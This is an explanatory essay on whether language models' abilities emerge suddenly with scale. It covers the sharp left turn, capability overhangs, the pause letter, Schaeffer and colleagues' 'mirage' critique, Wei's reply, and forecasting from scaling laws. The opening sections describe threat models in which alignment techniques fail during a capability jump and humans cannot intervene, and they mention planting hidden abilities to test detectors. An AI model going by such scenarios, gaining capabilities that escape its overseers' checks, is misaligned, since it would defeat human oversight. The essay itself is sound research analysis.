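In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, AI safety researchers at DeepMind, split the sharp left turn into separate claims:

1. An AI's capabilities generalise to many fields for which nobody trained it.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before the transition fail during it.
3. People cannot intervene successfully, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't solve the problem.

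They added two optional claims to the first: that capabilities in different fields all generalise at the same time, and that they do so in a discrete transition rather than continuously. Each would make the danger greater. But a transition that took a year, with everybody watching, could still be a sharp left turn if nobody managed to align the system before it became too powerful. The argument over the shape of capability curves therefore bears mainly on an optional part of the theory.

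Krakovna and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the discrete version, called a capability overhang. An AI improves steadily at many skills but can't make full use of them because it lacks one further skill. When it acquires that skill, or receives an input that makes up for the lack, its performance improves in many fields at once. The missing skill might be situational awareness, meaning the system knows that it is an AI and how its developers train and use it. The input could be as simple as the right prompt.

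In a hypothetical case, a model's exam scores in chemistry, law, accounting and programming rise by three points with each new version. But it finishes only 2 percent of week-long projects in any field, because it loses track of its plan. The next version has learned to keep reliable notes and finishes half the projects in all four fields, while its exam scores rise by the usual three points.

GPT-3 could learn to add three-digit numbers without anything else changing at the same time. An overhang, by contrast, would produce simultaneous jumps on whole projects, possibly with no jump on tests of the separate skills. So whether scores on individual tests rise suddenly or smoothly doesn't show whether overhangs exist. The closest case to an overhang from 2022 is probably MMLU, if Zhao and colleagues are right that models had the knowledge before they could handle the multiple-choice format.

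How far an AI could jump also depends on how much unused ability has built up. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee analogy applies here too. If developers knew that one missing skill was spoiling a dozen products, they would work hard on it, and would probably get a poor version before a good one. This makes a large overhang unlikely when developers know what is missing, but the argument is weaker when they don't.

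### From single tasks to general capability

For anyone who did rely on the benchmark results, the hardest step is from jumps on single tasks to a jump in general capability, because many separate jumps can add up to a smooth average. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues list differ by a factor of up to about 28,000, or nearly 15 doublings of training compute. If a benchmark had 200 tasks, and models went straight from total failure to total success on each one at thresholds spread evenly over that range, each doubling would add 13 or 14 tasks. The average score would rise by about 7 points per doubling, so general capability would improve at a constant rate even though every ability appeared suddenly.

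Average performance across tasks jumps only if many abilities appear at about the same scale, which requires a common cause. Yudkowsky's core of general intelligence would be such a cause, as would the missing skill in an overhang. The 2022 experiments were poorly suited to finding one, because researchers mostly tested tasks one at a time, on models too far apart in size to show whether several abilities had appeared together.

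But a smooth average is only limited reassurance, because a narrow ability can still be dangerous. If breaking into a power company's network takes five skills and current models have four of them, a new model that acquires the fifth makes the attack possible, while the average over 200 tasks rises by only half a point. Steinhardt's warning about hacking requires only a narrow jump like this, but Soares's prediction requires a broader one, because an AI that is very good at one kind of attack is still far from mastering physics, bioengineering and psychology.

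### Abilities that nobody has tested for

Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, and colleagues including Carlini and Steinhardt used emergence to argue that large laboratories should scan their models for dangerous abilities that no one had yet observed. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), they reasoned that people can make a model safer if they know what it can do, but that large models often have abilities their designers don't initially notice.

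One of their examples involved a better way of using an existing model, with no increase in scale. After the release of a model that links images with text, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made its synthesised pictures much better. Unreal Engine is a program for video-game graphics.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a constantly updated set of tests for hazards such as carrying out malicious instructions in code or writing convincing falsehoods. Researchers could check the tests by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether the tests found it. Laboratories might also learn to predict a model's abilities from its parameters alone. If they found a dangerous ability, they could try to train the model to forget it, although it might be hard to tell whether the ability was gone or only harder to reach.

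In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika added the findings of Ganguli and colleagues to this argument in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They listed "emergent functionality" among eight hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. They reasoned that new capabilities or goals may appear spontaneously, that operators may discover some of them only after deployment, and that by then the damage may be irreversible. They recommended anomaly detection, in which software identifies unusual behaviour and either alerts a person or switches the system to a cautious fallback.

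The empirical findings behind the phrase "capabilities or goals" concerned only capabilities. Ganguli and colleagues and the researchers who discovered grokking reported changes in what models could do, but neither group found a model that had acquired a new goal. For goals, Hendrycks and Mazeika relied on more general considerations, such as the tendency of departments in a large company to pursue their own interests. The proposed remedy was also immature. Hendrycks and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that detectors for large-scale images still couldn't reliably identify random noise as unusual.

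Still, the Unreal Engine example points to the best argument for sudden surprises in this period, and it doesn't need a jump on any graph:

1. Large models learn abilities that nobody set out to teach them.
2. Testers find only the abilities they think of looking for, with the techniques they have at the time.
3. Users have found further abilities in models that were already public.

A model already in use may therefore have a dangerous ability, and clean test results are weak evidence that it has none. The ability would seem sudden to the people affected, even if it had improved smoothly over several generations of models. Ganguli and colleagues' experiment on predicting reoffending had already shown a gradual gain of this kind. A better metric can't solve the problem, because an untested ability has no scores to recalculate. Proponents of continuity have to take this seriously, because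 people can follow gradual progress only if they measure the right things.

The argument has limits as a case for a sudden takeoff. The existing model already has any hidden ability, so discovering one can't take AI beyond what that model can do. The examples were also fairly mild, and better pictures are little evidence of how often a dangerous ability escapes notice. Testing more widely, as Hendrycks recommended, would reduce the problem, though nobody could be sure they had thought of everything.

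### The pause letter

The idea reached a much larger audience on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people signed it. They called on all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They described the pause as a step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

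The Future of Life Institute gave no reference for that phrase. The letter's notes list papers by Hendrycks and Mazeika and by Ngo as research on the risks of AI, but not those by Wei and colleagues or Ganguli and colleagues. Readers could find the experiments only indirectly, for instance through Hendrycks and Mazeika's citation of Ganguli and colleagues.

The signatories argued for a pause mostly on other grounds. They said that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that nobody was planning for the consequences with enough care. Emergence is relevant mainly to the claim about prediction. The demand and nearly all of the reasoning would be the same without the words "with emergent capabilities".

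## The 2023 critique: sudden jumps as a product of the scoring method

On 28 April 2023, five weeks after the pause letter, Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University posted the first version of their critique. According to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, one of the university's AI institutes, Schaeffer became suspicious during a lecture on emergent abilities because many of them seemed to appear only when researchers scored the models in very specific ways. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later gave the work an Outstanding Paper award.

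The BIG-Bench contributors had already seen jumps turn into smooth curves under other metrics, and Wei and colleagues had considered the choice of metric as an explanation and found it incomplete. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further by expressing the idea as a formula and testing its predictions. Their introduction also mentions the safety concern that larger models might master dangerous skills without warning, and it cites Steinhardt, Hendrycks, and Krakovna and colleagues' analysis of the sharp left turn.

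Schaeffer and colleagues use "emergent abilities" to mean sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs on specific tasks as scale increases. This definition covers only sharpness and predictability, so even if the critique were right about every benchmark, it could not settle how broadly capabilities would improve or how quickly in calendar time.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

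The argument starts with a family of models whose loss falls steadily as they get bigger. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so more parameters mean a lower loss. This is the same kind of scaling law as before, with parameters in place of compute and the minus sign moved into α. The argument doesn't depend on this exact form, as long as the loss falls smoothly.

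Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the chance p that the model produces the right token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

This chance rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is

exact match ≈ p^L

A softer metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside insertions and deletions, its average is

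edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

Edit distance falls linearly as p rises, whereas p^L stays close to zero until p is fairly high. The table shows both for a ten-digit answer with one token per digit.

| Chance of getting a digit right (p) | Per-token loss | Exact match | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

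The first two steps down the table each remove two wrong digits, but the first adds less than 3 points to the exact-match score and the second adds 32. The last step removes less than one wrong digit and adds 56 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would think the first two models could hardly do the task and the third had suddenly learned it.

A small test set makes this worse. With 100 questions, scores can only be whole percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is 0.1 percent will get every question wrong about nine times out of ten and score zero. Researchers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Some real test sets are far smaller. One of the six tasks on which Wei and colleagues compared LaMDA's scores with its loss had only 32 questions.

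The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get continuously higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short period of training.

Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different explanation, because the answer is often a single token. The score on a question jumps when the right option becomes more probable than the wrong ones. Suppose there are two options, and four successive models give the right one a probability of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The first three models get no credit and the fourth gets full credit, although its probability is only 0.02 higher than the third's. The Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, improves gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and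 0.24 (lower is better).

The third factor Schaeffer and colleagues cite is that researchers have tested too few large models. The Gopher family, for example, has a wide gap between model sizes.

The formula also limits how sudden a rise can be. Putting the steps together gives

exact match ≈ exp(−L × (N / c)^α)

On a plot of exact-match accuracy against model size on a logarithmic scale, a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models but does not make it steeper. Only α affects the steepness. For exact match to rise from 1 to 90 percent, the loss has to fall about 44-fold. That takes 44 times as many parameters if α is −1, and almost 300,000 times as many if α is −0.3.

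GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent between 13 and 175 billion parameters. By this formula, its loss on the digits must have fallen about 11-fold, which requires an α of about −0.93. With an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier example for ordinary text, the average loss would fall by only about 12 percent over the same range. The metric can therefore explain why nobody saw the smaller models improving, but not why models get better at sums so much faster than at text in general. The critique assumes only that the loss on the task falls smoothly, so it doesn't depend on explaining that difference. Forecasting when the next jump will come does require an explanation, or at least a measurement of the loss on the particular task.

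### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

GPT-3 was an obvious place to test the formula, since it had supplied the best-known arithmetic jumps and outsiders could query it. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models two tasks, multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers and adding a pair of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They made three predictions:

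1. Replacing exact match with token edit distance should turn the jump into a smooth improvement.
2. With enough test questions, even the small models should score above chance on exact match.
3. As answers get longer, exact match should fall geometrically, by a roughly constant factor per extra digit, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length.

The first test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring, so any difference between the two curves had to come from the metric. On answers of four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump, while edit distance showed steady improvement from one model to the next. The second test added more questions and found that all the models scored above chance on both tasks. The third prediction, that exact match would fall geometrically with answer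 length, also held approximately. It is the most informative of the three because it tests the formula itself, which would have failed if errors on different digits had been strongly linked.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced. They note that the edit-distance curves have visible irregularities, and that Schaeffer and colleagues say their formula "qualitatively" matches the data but give no error bounds or statistical test. They also object to the plot for the second prediction because it shows accuracy on a logarithmic scale. A rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent between one model and the next is very large, but on this scale it takes up no more room than a rise from 1 to 10 percent.

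The point about the scale is correct, but it doesn't undermine the second prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a logarithmic scale to show that the small models' scores were tiny rather than zero, as they had predicted. But plotting the scores this way doesn't remove the large gain in exact match, which their own formula implies. The word "evaporate" in their figure captions fits the edit-distance result much better than this one.

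The small number of models is a bigger limitation. The arithmetic jump falls between the models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. A curve through four points can show that no step stands out, but not how models in the gap would have behaved. The same gap weakened the original claims of sharpness, so it doesn't favour either side.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that they chose edit distance because it changes in proportion to per-token error, and that they weren't trying to measure how useful the answer is. But a model can also reduce its edit distance by learning that such a sum has four or five digits, or by guessing the first digit from the first digits of the two numbers. Some of the smooth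 early improvement may therefore come from shortcuts that have little to do with adding. The curve would then be smooth partly because it combines several skills, one of which could still have appeared suddenly.

### BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Most other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results. They reasoned that if emergent abilities were properties of particular models and tasks, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric, but if the metric was responsible, the jumps should appear mostly under a few.

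Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo calculated the BIG-Bench breakthroughness score, which they call the emergence score, for each combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. (The Stanford HAI article on the first version of the paper gives the total number of metrics as 29.) Because a high score only suggests a jump, they also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. Those abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92 percent of them appeared under either exact match or the all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions.

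This is good evidence that jumps and harsh metrics go together, but the percentage is hard to interpret alone. If nearly all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics, nearly all the jumps would appear under them whatever their cause. The 39 metrics also differ greatly in how many tasks they apply to. Several are specialised measures of gender bias, and a metric used on only a few tasks has few chances to show a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, so a jump in the model's outputs themselves should have appeared under the other metrics too.

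Berti and colleagues object that the critique counts a result as emergent only if its emergence score is above 100, and think scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify. The cutoff affects the count of 5 metrics but not the 92 percent figure, which comes from the hand-made list.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some reported jumps could be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and around 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although these figures multiply to 88,000, and few tasks use every metric. If noise produced a convincing jump in one combination out of a thousand, a search through all 88,000 would find about 88. Researchers who publish a list of jumps should therefore check how many to expect from noise, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that earlier claims lacked this control.

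The second test used LaMDA, because BIG-Bench includes that model family's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under all-or-nothing grading and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Wei and colleagues had argued in 2022 that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, since they also appear on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer in which errors can build up. But the LaMDA result shows that all-or-nothing grading can hide gradual progress even when the answer is a single choice.

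However, the sample included only three tasks, according to Berti and colleagues, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump in the first place. The two clear cases show that the effect is real, but they are little evidence of how common it is. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later found thresholds on MMLU that persisted under the Brier score, so the result does not hold for every multiple-choice test.

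### Producing jumps in image models

If a harsh metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this in computer vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden new abilities in image models. Miranda told the website AIhub in 2024 that this was the reverse of the language experiments, in which the team had moved from a harsh metric to a soft one.

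"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested a series of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The paper then defined a new metric, the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this share stayed low and then rose sharply, because many images had errors just above the cutoff and a small improvement brought them all below it.

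"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports a similar result for networks that recognise handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images rose with network size in the usual way. When networks got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match. A network that recognises 80 percent of digits will get all ten in a group right about 11 percent of the time, and one that recognises 98 percent will do so about 82 percent of the time. Because the images are chosen separately, the errors are independent, so the formula is more reliable here than for language.

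The induced curves look much like published ones, including those for the periodic-table task and MMLU. But this resemblance can't establish that the published jumps have the same cause, because a model that acquired a skill suddenly could produce the same curve. The vision experiments show that a metric can produce a jump without a sudden change in the model's ability, and anyone who reports a jump now has to rule out that explanation.

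### What the formula leaves out

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the tokens of an answer are independent, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true. They also assume that every token is equally hard, which they call "empirically false" in the appendix. These two assumptions matter, but the step they describe there as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry" is harmless, since p^L is exact if both assumptions hold.

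Suppose a model has learned to carry digits but applies the method correctly in only 90 percent of ten-digit sums and produces nonsense in the rest. It will get roughly 90 percent of digits right, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of about 35 percent. The real score will be 90 percent, because the errors all fall in the same few sums. If a slightly smaller model doesn't know the method at all, both exact match and edit distance will jump between the two models, and changing the metric won't smooth the curve. The critique therefore works better for tasks where models make scattered mistakes than for tasks where success depends on having found the right method. The geometric decline in GPT-3's scores suggests that its arithmetic was roughly of the first kind.

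Schaeffer and colleagues also could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private. This matters because PaLM was the first model to beat chance on nearly two-thirds of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent. The critique therefore did not directly test Gopher's jump on MMLU, PaLM's success on Word in Context, or most of the tasks on that list. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably concluded that science suffers when companies keep models and their outputs private.

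Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", but they deny having shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also discuss two rival explanations and reject neither. Caballero and colleagues propose that performance follows a power law with occasional breaks, in which case some jumps would be real. Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn many separate small skills, and that a task becomes possible once a model has all the skills the task requires. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some abilities might really appear abruptly, while the apparent jumps in others are due to the metric.

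The rest of the text is less carefully worded. The main figure's caption describes emergent abilities, without qualification, as "created by the researcher's chosen metrics", and Schaeffer was just as categorical in the Stanford HAI article. Readers who knew only the title and that figure could easily have come away believing much more than the experiments support.

### Jason Wei's reply

Wei, who had led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, answered later in 2023 in a blog post titled *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps under exact match become smooth under other metrics, but he didn't think this made the jumps unimportant.

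Wei's first reason was that people often want the exact answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Miranda has the opposite intuition. He told AIhub that a high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because nobody concludes from one slip that the student can't do mathematics.

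The critique does not really answer Wei here, and Schaeffer and colleagues list the matter among their limitations. They write that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether people's own judgements have thresholds. The two positions are compatible because they serve different purposes. Suppose an attack on a computer network requires ten steps in a row. A model that completes each step 70 percent of the time will carry out the whole attack in about 3 percent of attempts, and a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time will succeed in about 35 percent. The network's owner cares about the success rate for the whole attack. An evaluator who wants advance warning should measure the per-step rate, which was already high while the attack still almost always failed. Discontinuity proponents can therefore be right that the danger rises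 steeply even if continuity proponents are right that somebody could have predicted it.

But the evaluator must know what the steps are. Windows on Theory argues that we can't break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them. We may then be unable to predict which new tasks a model will be able to do, even with a precise forecast of its loss. The post concludes that not all emergent abilities are mirages, because many useful tasks, particularly those that involve long chains of reasoning, require every step to succeed.

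#### Kinks that remain under softer metrics

Wei's second point was that smooth improvement on some tasks doesn't imply smooth improvement on all of them. He cited the 2022 paper's loss curves and the jumps it still found under partial-credit scoring. On one task, converting words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink.

Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer to the partial-credit results. Two of the metrics involved, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words in an answer with those in a reference text. Simulations in the critique's appendix show that versions of both fall steeply when the per-token error rate rises slightly, for instance from 5 to 10 percent. A jump in such a score is therefore poor evidence that the model itself improved suddenly. BLEU is particularly odd because it multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs,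 triples and runs of four, then takes a root. A perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four.

The 2023 critique doesn't explain the bend in the loss. It assumes that the loss on a task falls smoothly and that the metric then distorts it. If the loss bends at the same scale as the score, the metric can't account for all of the suddenness. Wei and colleagues had reported such a bend on all three of the written-answer tasks they examined, although Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the score. Three tasks in one model family can't show how common such bends are, but they do show that the critique can't cover every case. Zhao and colleagues later found that training runs of small models still fell into separate groups of successes and failures under a continuous metric.

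Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, made much the same objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* He praised the critique for separating a multistep task into its parts, but said the literature still contains jumps on one-step predictions and under continuous metrics.

Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. If p, the per-token probability of the right answer, rises with scale, then p^L must rise too. For the formula to hold, p must have fallen for a while, which makes these tasks a better counterexample than arithmetic. Medium-sized models may learn a plausible but wrong approach that larger ones abandon.

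#### The spacing of models and the axis of the plot

Some critics had blamed the plots rather than the metrics, because a logarithmic horizontal axis can make a rise look steeper. Wei redrew one of his figures with a linear axis, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. He also argued that the logarithmic axis was appropriate because developers increase model size by multiples. Each PaLM model, for instance, is about eight times the size of the one before.

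Others had argued that performance would look continuous if researchers tested enough model sizes. Wei agreed that this was reasonable in theory, since nobody expects one extra parameter to take a million-parameter model from 50 to 90 percent. But he thought that extending the flat part of the curve would still give the wrong forecast. He said OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but nobody could predict some behaviours even from models with half the compute.

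This objection to the critique fairly describes what researchers could do at the time, but it assumes that a forecaster has only the flat scores to work with. Schaeffer and colleagues' second prediction was that the scores aren't really flat, and that researchers could see them rising if they tested enough questions.

#### Whether a smooth metric can forecast a hard one

Wei's most demanding condition was that a smooth substitute help predict the hard score people care about, such as exact match, which he said would make it very significant. Before training a large model, researchers would measure the loss and accuracy of several small ones, predict the large model's loss, and convert that prediction into an exact-match score. He had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this for exact match or multiple-choice questions. He had not been able to tell from his own loss curves where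 the jump would come.

Schaeffer and colleagues meet this condition only in part. Their formula links per-token accuracy to exact match, and on GPT-3's arithmetic it correctly described how scores would change with the length of the answer. But they analysed existing models, and never predicted a larger model's score from smaller ones and then checked it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain when an abrupt improvement will appear or under which metrics, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. She is right about the timing, but her conclusion is a little too strong, since the formula shows which kinds of metric to distrust.

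One forecast of the kind Wei wanted already existed. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described how the company had predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from models trained with at most 1,000 times less compute. With C for compute and the average taken over problems, the fitted relation was

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

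The mirage formula has the same form. If exact match is exp(−L × (N / c)^α), then its negative logarithm is a power law in model size. So both groups found that the logarithm of an all-or-nothing score can follow a smooth law. OpenAI also had to measure the low pass rates of small models precisely enough to fit a line, as the point about test-set size would suggest. OpenAI succeeded only on a subset of the problems, and noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

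Performance on multiple-choice tests proved harder to predict. A year after the critique, its three authors and several others investigated why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They found that even the Brier score did not restore predictability, because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, and those fluctuate with scale. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question is scored as correct if the other options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5.

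## How the critique was used to argue for gradual progress, 2023 to 2024

By the time the 2024 follow-up showed the problem with multiple-choice scores, other people had been citing the original critique for a year as a reason to expect plenty of warning before AI became dangerous. Some argued only that researchers should build better tests. Others concluded that deception would develop slowly, or that nobody could create general intelligence by accident, but both conclusions depend on assumptions that experiments on arithmetic can't establish.

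### General intelligence as "foreseeable"

Stanford HAI published its article on 8 May 2023, ten days after the critique first appeared. Katharine Miller, who wrote it, quoted the pause letter's phrase about emergent capabilities and described the fear behind it, that a bigger model might be unpredictable and perhaps malevolent. Schaeffer thought people could perhaps stop worrying about this. Under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", Miller told readers not to worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Schaeffer told her that AGI might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

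Using the critique to argue for gradual progress would be reasonable for four-digit addition, because researchers can write as many sums as they like, know every right answer, and can count the wrong digits. AGI has no comparable set of right answers, and there is no agreed list of parts whose gradual improvement would add up to it. The critique also examined one task at a time, so it has little bearing on whether many abilities would appear together, which is what would make a system general.

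Confusion over the word "emergence" made the inference from the critique to gradual progress look easier than it was. Schaeffer told Miller there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", which is an older sense of emergence from the study of complex systems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, distinguishes this sense from the newer one. According to CSET, all deep learning involves emergence in the older sense, because it is hard to predict a network's internal properties by looking at its individual parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested for the newer sense, in which scores jump unpredictably with scale, and changing the metric could not settle whether models show emergence in the older sense.

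Miller also wrote that people sometimes call emergent properties "sharp left turns" because of their shape on a graph. Soares had used the phrase for an AI that masters many fields while its good behaviour fails to extend to them, and Krakovna and colleagues had treated abruptness as an optional part of his theory. Readers who knew the phrase only from Miller could wrongly conclude that scoring arithmetic by edit distance had refuted Soares's argument.

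### Barnett's linkpost

Matthew Barnett, who had defended trend lines against gwern in 2021, responded sooner and more carefully. On 2 May 2023, four days after the critique appeared, he posted its abstract on LessWrong and added two inferences. First, if AI abilities are predictable, people can forecast dangerous ones. He thought this strengthened the case for creating a large number of benchmarks and measuring how scores on them change with scale. Second, the result gave "some evidence against" the idea that understanding is discontinuous, with important abilities suddenly coming together at some level. He loosely described this idea as one of the main intuitions behind "foom", a nickname for a very sudden takeoff.

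The first inference is conditional, and the work it supports would mostly be worth doing anyway. The second is harder to defend, because in a capability overhang, scores on separate tests could improve smoothly until the abilities suddenly combined. A commenter who wanted more people to read the critique still called it "very weak evidence" on this point.

Removing evidence for a view is different from finding evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks a sudden takeoff is 30 percent likely, reads Wei and colleagues' catalogue, and moves to 40 percent. If the person then concludes after reading the critique that every jump in the catalogue came from the metric, the estimate should return to about 30 percent. Going much lower would require evidence that broad capability improves smoothly, and smooth curves for digits in a sum are only weak evidence of that.

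Most of the discussion under the post was about whether smooth curves are useful. One reader said they did not know what to do with a straight line on an abstract graph, because they did not know at what perplexity a model could refactor a codebase by itself, develop a new pathogen or improve its own training. The reader quoted gwern's 2021 reply to Barnett, in which gwern had made the same complaint.

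A defender of the critique replied to a sceptic that, if a benchmark measured hacking well, the critique implied that its scores would be predictable after the right adjustment for non-linear scoring. The sceptic had never seen this work. In the cases the sceptic could remember, either progress on the benchmark was not very smooth or the benchmark stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time. To the sceptic, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seemed to have had basically no precursor. The defender blamed a lack of effort, since few people had tried to build good benchmarks even for mathematics, and the sceptic conceded that nobody had tried very hard. They agreed on the state of the evidence in 2023 but disagreed about what more effort would produce.

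A sharper dispute was over whether the critics had chosen their metric in hindsight. Anyone can straighten a steadily rising curve by rescaling its axis once all the points are known. One objector noted that the designers of the original tasks had picked accuracy without thinking about scaling, whereas the critics had picked edit distance to remove a known jump. The critique's defenders answered that partial credit is a natural idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show no discontinuities on most benchmarks.

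This was the best reply available because it could turn out to be false, but it concerns only the smoothness of the soft scores. A later commenter posed a harder test by asking what the new metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since. The critics had already reported a discouraging result in their own 2024 follow-up, where the Brier score did not make accuracy on multiple-choice questions predictable.

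### From a smooth curve to a usable forecast

Sanmi Koyejo, the critique's senior author, told Quanta Magazine in February 2024 that "the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for". The magazine's subtitle described emergent abilities as developing "gradually and predictably, depending on how you measure them", which combines two claims that need separate evidence.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion explained why predictability matters more by comparing two claims. The first is that language models will suddenly become competent hackers at 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, and the second is that they will do so at some level nobody can know in advance. Both are worrying, and the curve might look identical in each case, but the first gives a government a date to prepare for.

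Suppose a forecaster uses a smooth curve to predict that the next model will get each token right with probability p = 0.90, give or take 0.03. That is a good forecast by most standards. For an answer of L tokens that must all be right, the critique's formula p^L gives these chances of success.

| Tokens that must all be right | Accuracy 0.87 | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 35% | 48% |
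| 30 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.09% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

For a ten-token answer, the forecast success rate ranges from about 25 to 48 percent. For a fifty-token answer, the top of the range is almost thirty times the bottom. A small relative error in token accuracy is multiplied by roughly the number of tokens in the answer, so the forecast can be very uncertain even when token accuracy changes smoothly.

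How much this matters depends on what the forecaster has to decide. Even a 25 percent success rate is far from zero, which is enough to tell someone whether the next model will ever succeed at the ten-token task. But a company that has promised to add safeguards once the rate passes 40 percent does not know whether it will need them.

An error in forecasting token accuracy also makes the model size needed for a task uncertain. In the critique's formula, GPT-3's addition scores implied an exponent of about −0.93. With that exponent, an error of 0.03 in token accuracy shifts the predicted model size at which success reaches 35 percent by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. With an exponent of −0.3, the factor is 2.5 to 3.5. Both factors are much smaller than the thirteen-fold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, so a forecaster would usually name the right generation of model. At least for short tasks,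 forecast error alone therefore doesn't refute the argument that abilities can be foreseen.

But the forecaster had to be measuring the right thing. Computer scientist Boaz Barak's December 2023 post on Windows on Theory is mainly about this problem. If people can't break a task into steps until somebody has solved it, a forecaster could know exactly what loss a model trained with N FLOP will reach, but not which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

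Barak's own research shows how awkward this can be. He and five colleagues trained networks on parity problems, in which the network receives a string of bits and must predict whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being given those positions. During training, both the error rate and the loss drop abruptly, so the usual remedy of measuring loss instead of error does not smooth the curve. But the network's weights on the relevant positions grow more gradually.

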